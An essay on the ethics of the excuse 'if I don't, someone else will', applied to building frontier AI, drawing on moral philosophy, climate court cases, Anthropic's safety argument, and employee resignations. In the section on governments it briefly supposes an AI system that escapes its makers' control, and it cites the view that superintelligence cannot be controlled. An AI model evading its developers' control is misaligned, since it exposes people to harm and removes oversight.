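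Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) offers a way to evaluate acts that probably change nothing. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25. Most purchases have no effect on the farm, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more birds. If you don't know which purchase will do so, the expected effect of buying a chicken is one more chicken ordered. Similarly, if every tenth resignation from an AI company delayed its next model by ten weeks, the expected delay from a resignation would be one week, even though most would cause none.

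Julia Nefsky argued in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2012) that appealing to expected harm does not explain in general why it is wrong to contribute to a collective harm. Some harms have no precise point at which one more act makes things worse. Even where there is one, the expected harm may not be large enough to make the act wrong. An engineer who knows that the company has hundreds of good applicants for every job may reasonably estimate that the expected delay from refusing one is near zero. In a later paper, Nefsky argued that an act can help without making a difference by itself, as long as the effort might fail because too few people contribute. Refusing to build dangerous AI could help in this way if a slowdown is possible but needs more people to refuse.

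| View | Does it accept the excuse? |
|---|---|
| Glover's consequentialism | Yes, if taking part does no more harm overall than refusing, counting the influence on others |
| Kagan's expected effects | Yes, if the chance that refusing would prevent or delay harm is negligible or the benefits of taking part outweigh it |
| Parfit's principle about groups | Not for people who together cause a harm they could together avoid; less clear when a replacement is only waiting |
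| Williams's integrity | Not automatically, because a person's deepest commitments count as well as the outcome |
| Absolute prohibitions | Never, for the acts they forbid |

Many people who reject the excuse hold the last view. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* applies it to governments, arguing that Britain cannot justify selling arms by pointing out that other countries would sell them instead.

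### The same excuse in court

In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court considered this excuse in a case brought by Urgenda, an environmental foundation. The Dutch government argued that the country produced a tiny share of world emissions and could not solve the problem alone. The court upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25 percent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. It held that human rights law obliges the Netherlands to do its part against dangerous climate change whether or not other countries do theirs, since otherwise every country could escape responsibility by pointing to the others. The court also reasoned that every reduction helps because the world can emit only a limited amount before warming becomes dangerous, an argument that resembles Glover's answer to the bandits.

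The government had also warned that companies would move abroad, but a lower court dismissed the warning because the government offered no proof. According to International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)*, the final ruling added to the pressure for new climate measures, though the main Dutch climate law was already under way.

*Urgenda* is only a partial precedent for AI. Nobody in the case disputed the danger, a treaty already obliged countries to act, and governments had repeatedly endorsed emissions cuts of 25 to 40 percent for rich countries. Courts could therefore identify a minimum Dutch share. Governments have no such agreement on AI, and a court would struggle to determine one country's fair share of restraint.

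In Australia, critics call the excuse the "drug dealer's defence". The Conversation's *Why the drug dealer’s defence doesn’t work for exporting coal* describes how the environment minister relied on it in 2023 to defend her decisions on two coal mines. Four years earlier, the company Gloucester Resources had argued that if its proposed mine for steelmaking coal in New South Wales did not go ahead, investors would open new ones in countries such as India or Indonesia.

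The NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) rejected this argument from a mining company because the company had not proved that foreign mines would replace its own, and because developing countries might instead follow Australia's example. The judge, Brian Preston, also reasoned that an unacceptable harm does not become acceptable because some other, hypothetical project might cause it too. He cited a 2017 ruling in which an American appeals court called it irrational to assume that other mines would perfectly replace the coal from new leases.

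But Preston also found that existing and approved Australian mines could meet the demand. This helped rebut the claim that mining would move abroad, but it also suggests that steelmakers might have burned just as much coal without the new mine. The judge said the mine's effects on planning, scenery and the local community were enough to refuse it, so the climate argument was not essential to the result.

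Other courts have accepted the excuse. Fulcher and O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Market Substitution, Climate Change and Coal Royalty Revenue in Queensland and NSW*, report that Queensland's Land Court repeatedly did so until recently when it approved coal mines. In the Shell case, the environmental group Milieudefensie wanted the company to cut emissions from its operations and the fuel it sells by 45 percent. The Hague Court of Appeal refused to order this, mainly because it found no agreed percentage by which a single oil company should cut emissions. It added that Shell could comply by no longer reselling other producers' oil, which another trader would then sell instead.

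The judges in the Shell case accepted that limiting fuel production may reduce emissions, but saw too little evidence that limiting one company's resale of fuel would. By the same reasoning, refusing to train a frontier model does more than refusing to resell access to someone else's.

The burden of proof also differed between the cases. The Dutch government and the Australian mining company had to prove that replacement would happen, and both failed. In the Shell case, the campaigners had to prove that it would not happen, and they also failed. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the side that has to prove it will often lose.

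The Dutch Supreme Court is reviewing the Shell ruling and expects to decide in early 2027, according to Insurance Journal (2026). A second lawsuit, filed in April 2026, seeks to stop Shell from drilling new oil and gas fields (Milieudefensie, *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal*, 2026). That claim concerns production, so the argument about resale would not defeat it.

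### Can a careful company make AI safer by building it?

Dario Amodei's defence of Anthropic goes further than "someone else will build it". In his November essay, Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on how people build it, and that a careful company can make the total risk lower than if it did not exist, by publishing safety methods that others adopt and showing that responsible practices are affordable. He concedes that this works better for a leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission, and would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

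An example with invented numbers shows what the claim depends on. Without the careful company, its rivals do 100 units of development, each carrying 1 unit of risk. The careful company does 40 units at half that risk, which adds 20 units of risk. Its influence also cuts the risk of each unit of its rivals' development by 10 percent.

| Situation | Rivals' development | Rivals' risk | Careful company's risk | Total risk |
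|---|---|---|---|---|
| The careful company does not exist | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| It takes business from its rivals | 75 | 67.5 | 20 | 87.5 |
| It takes business, but rivals speed up to compete | 95 | 85.5 | 20 | 105.5 |

Anthropic lowers total risk only if its rivals contribute less than about 89 units of it. Anthropic can't guarantee this by being careful, because the result depends mostly on how rivals respond. Its good influence and the harm from extra competition are both hard to measure.

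Critics say that this defence gives everyone permission to race, and its history partly supports them. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google to develop powerful AI safely. Several of its researchers, including Amodei, then left to found Anthropic because they wanted a more careful company. The same reasoning thus helped create two of the three leading American developers, much like one of Glover's downward spirals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, so a careful company's version would be as deadly as anyone else's.

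Karpf rejects the premise that someone else will build it, writing that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because regulation changes what companies find profitable. A company that earns billions from taking part also has a strong reason to overestimate how good its influence is and how quickly others would replace it.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire, and other companies, including Palantir, took over the work. But the protest led Google to promise not to develop AI for weapons, and that promise stayed in its principles until 2025.

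Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them. He now leads the AI Futures Project, whose proposals for slowing development are part of the current debate. OpenAI could easily replace him as a researcher, but his replacement would not have done these things. They are side effects of the kind Glover described, though few employees who resign get as much attention.

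### Do governments have a better excuse?

A government has a duty to protect its citizens, whereas a company that stops building frontier AI mainly loses money. Glover notes that a country in a balance of threats might disarm after asking what would happen if every country did, and be destroyed because no other country followed. If a rival's AI could cripple hospitals or disarm an army, a government has a much better reason to build a defence than a company has to protect its market share.

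But this reason covers only AI that protects people. A government can use the reason to justify building a system that finds and repairs weaknesses in the country's networks. It is much less convincing for a system that might escape its makers' control, since building one at home exposes citizens to the danger they need protection from.

The claim that someone else will build it is weaker for the American government than for an American company or engineer. When an engineer resigns, another can take the job, and when a company stops, its competitors can hire its staff and win its customers. The US government can prevent both by binding every American developer at once. Foreign rivals would remain, but as long as the chip controls work, they could replace only part of the lost development. A small country's restraint, by contrast, hardly changes total development. The court in *Urgenda* held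 that a small country must still do its share, but that argument works best where every contribution counts and countries have agreed on their shares.

Anyone who builds dangerous AI only because others will should be willing to stop if the others verifiably stop. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office to ask the company to promise that it would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading developers did the same. The promise would require nothing until others agreed, so a company that sincerely relies on the excuse has little reason to refuse it.

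Governments could make the same promise to each other. The Trump administration has instead opposed global rules and made winning the race a goal in itself. A government that would keep building even if its rivals stopped cannot excuse itself by saying that they will build it anyway.
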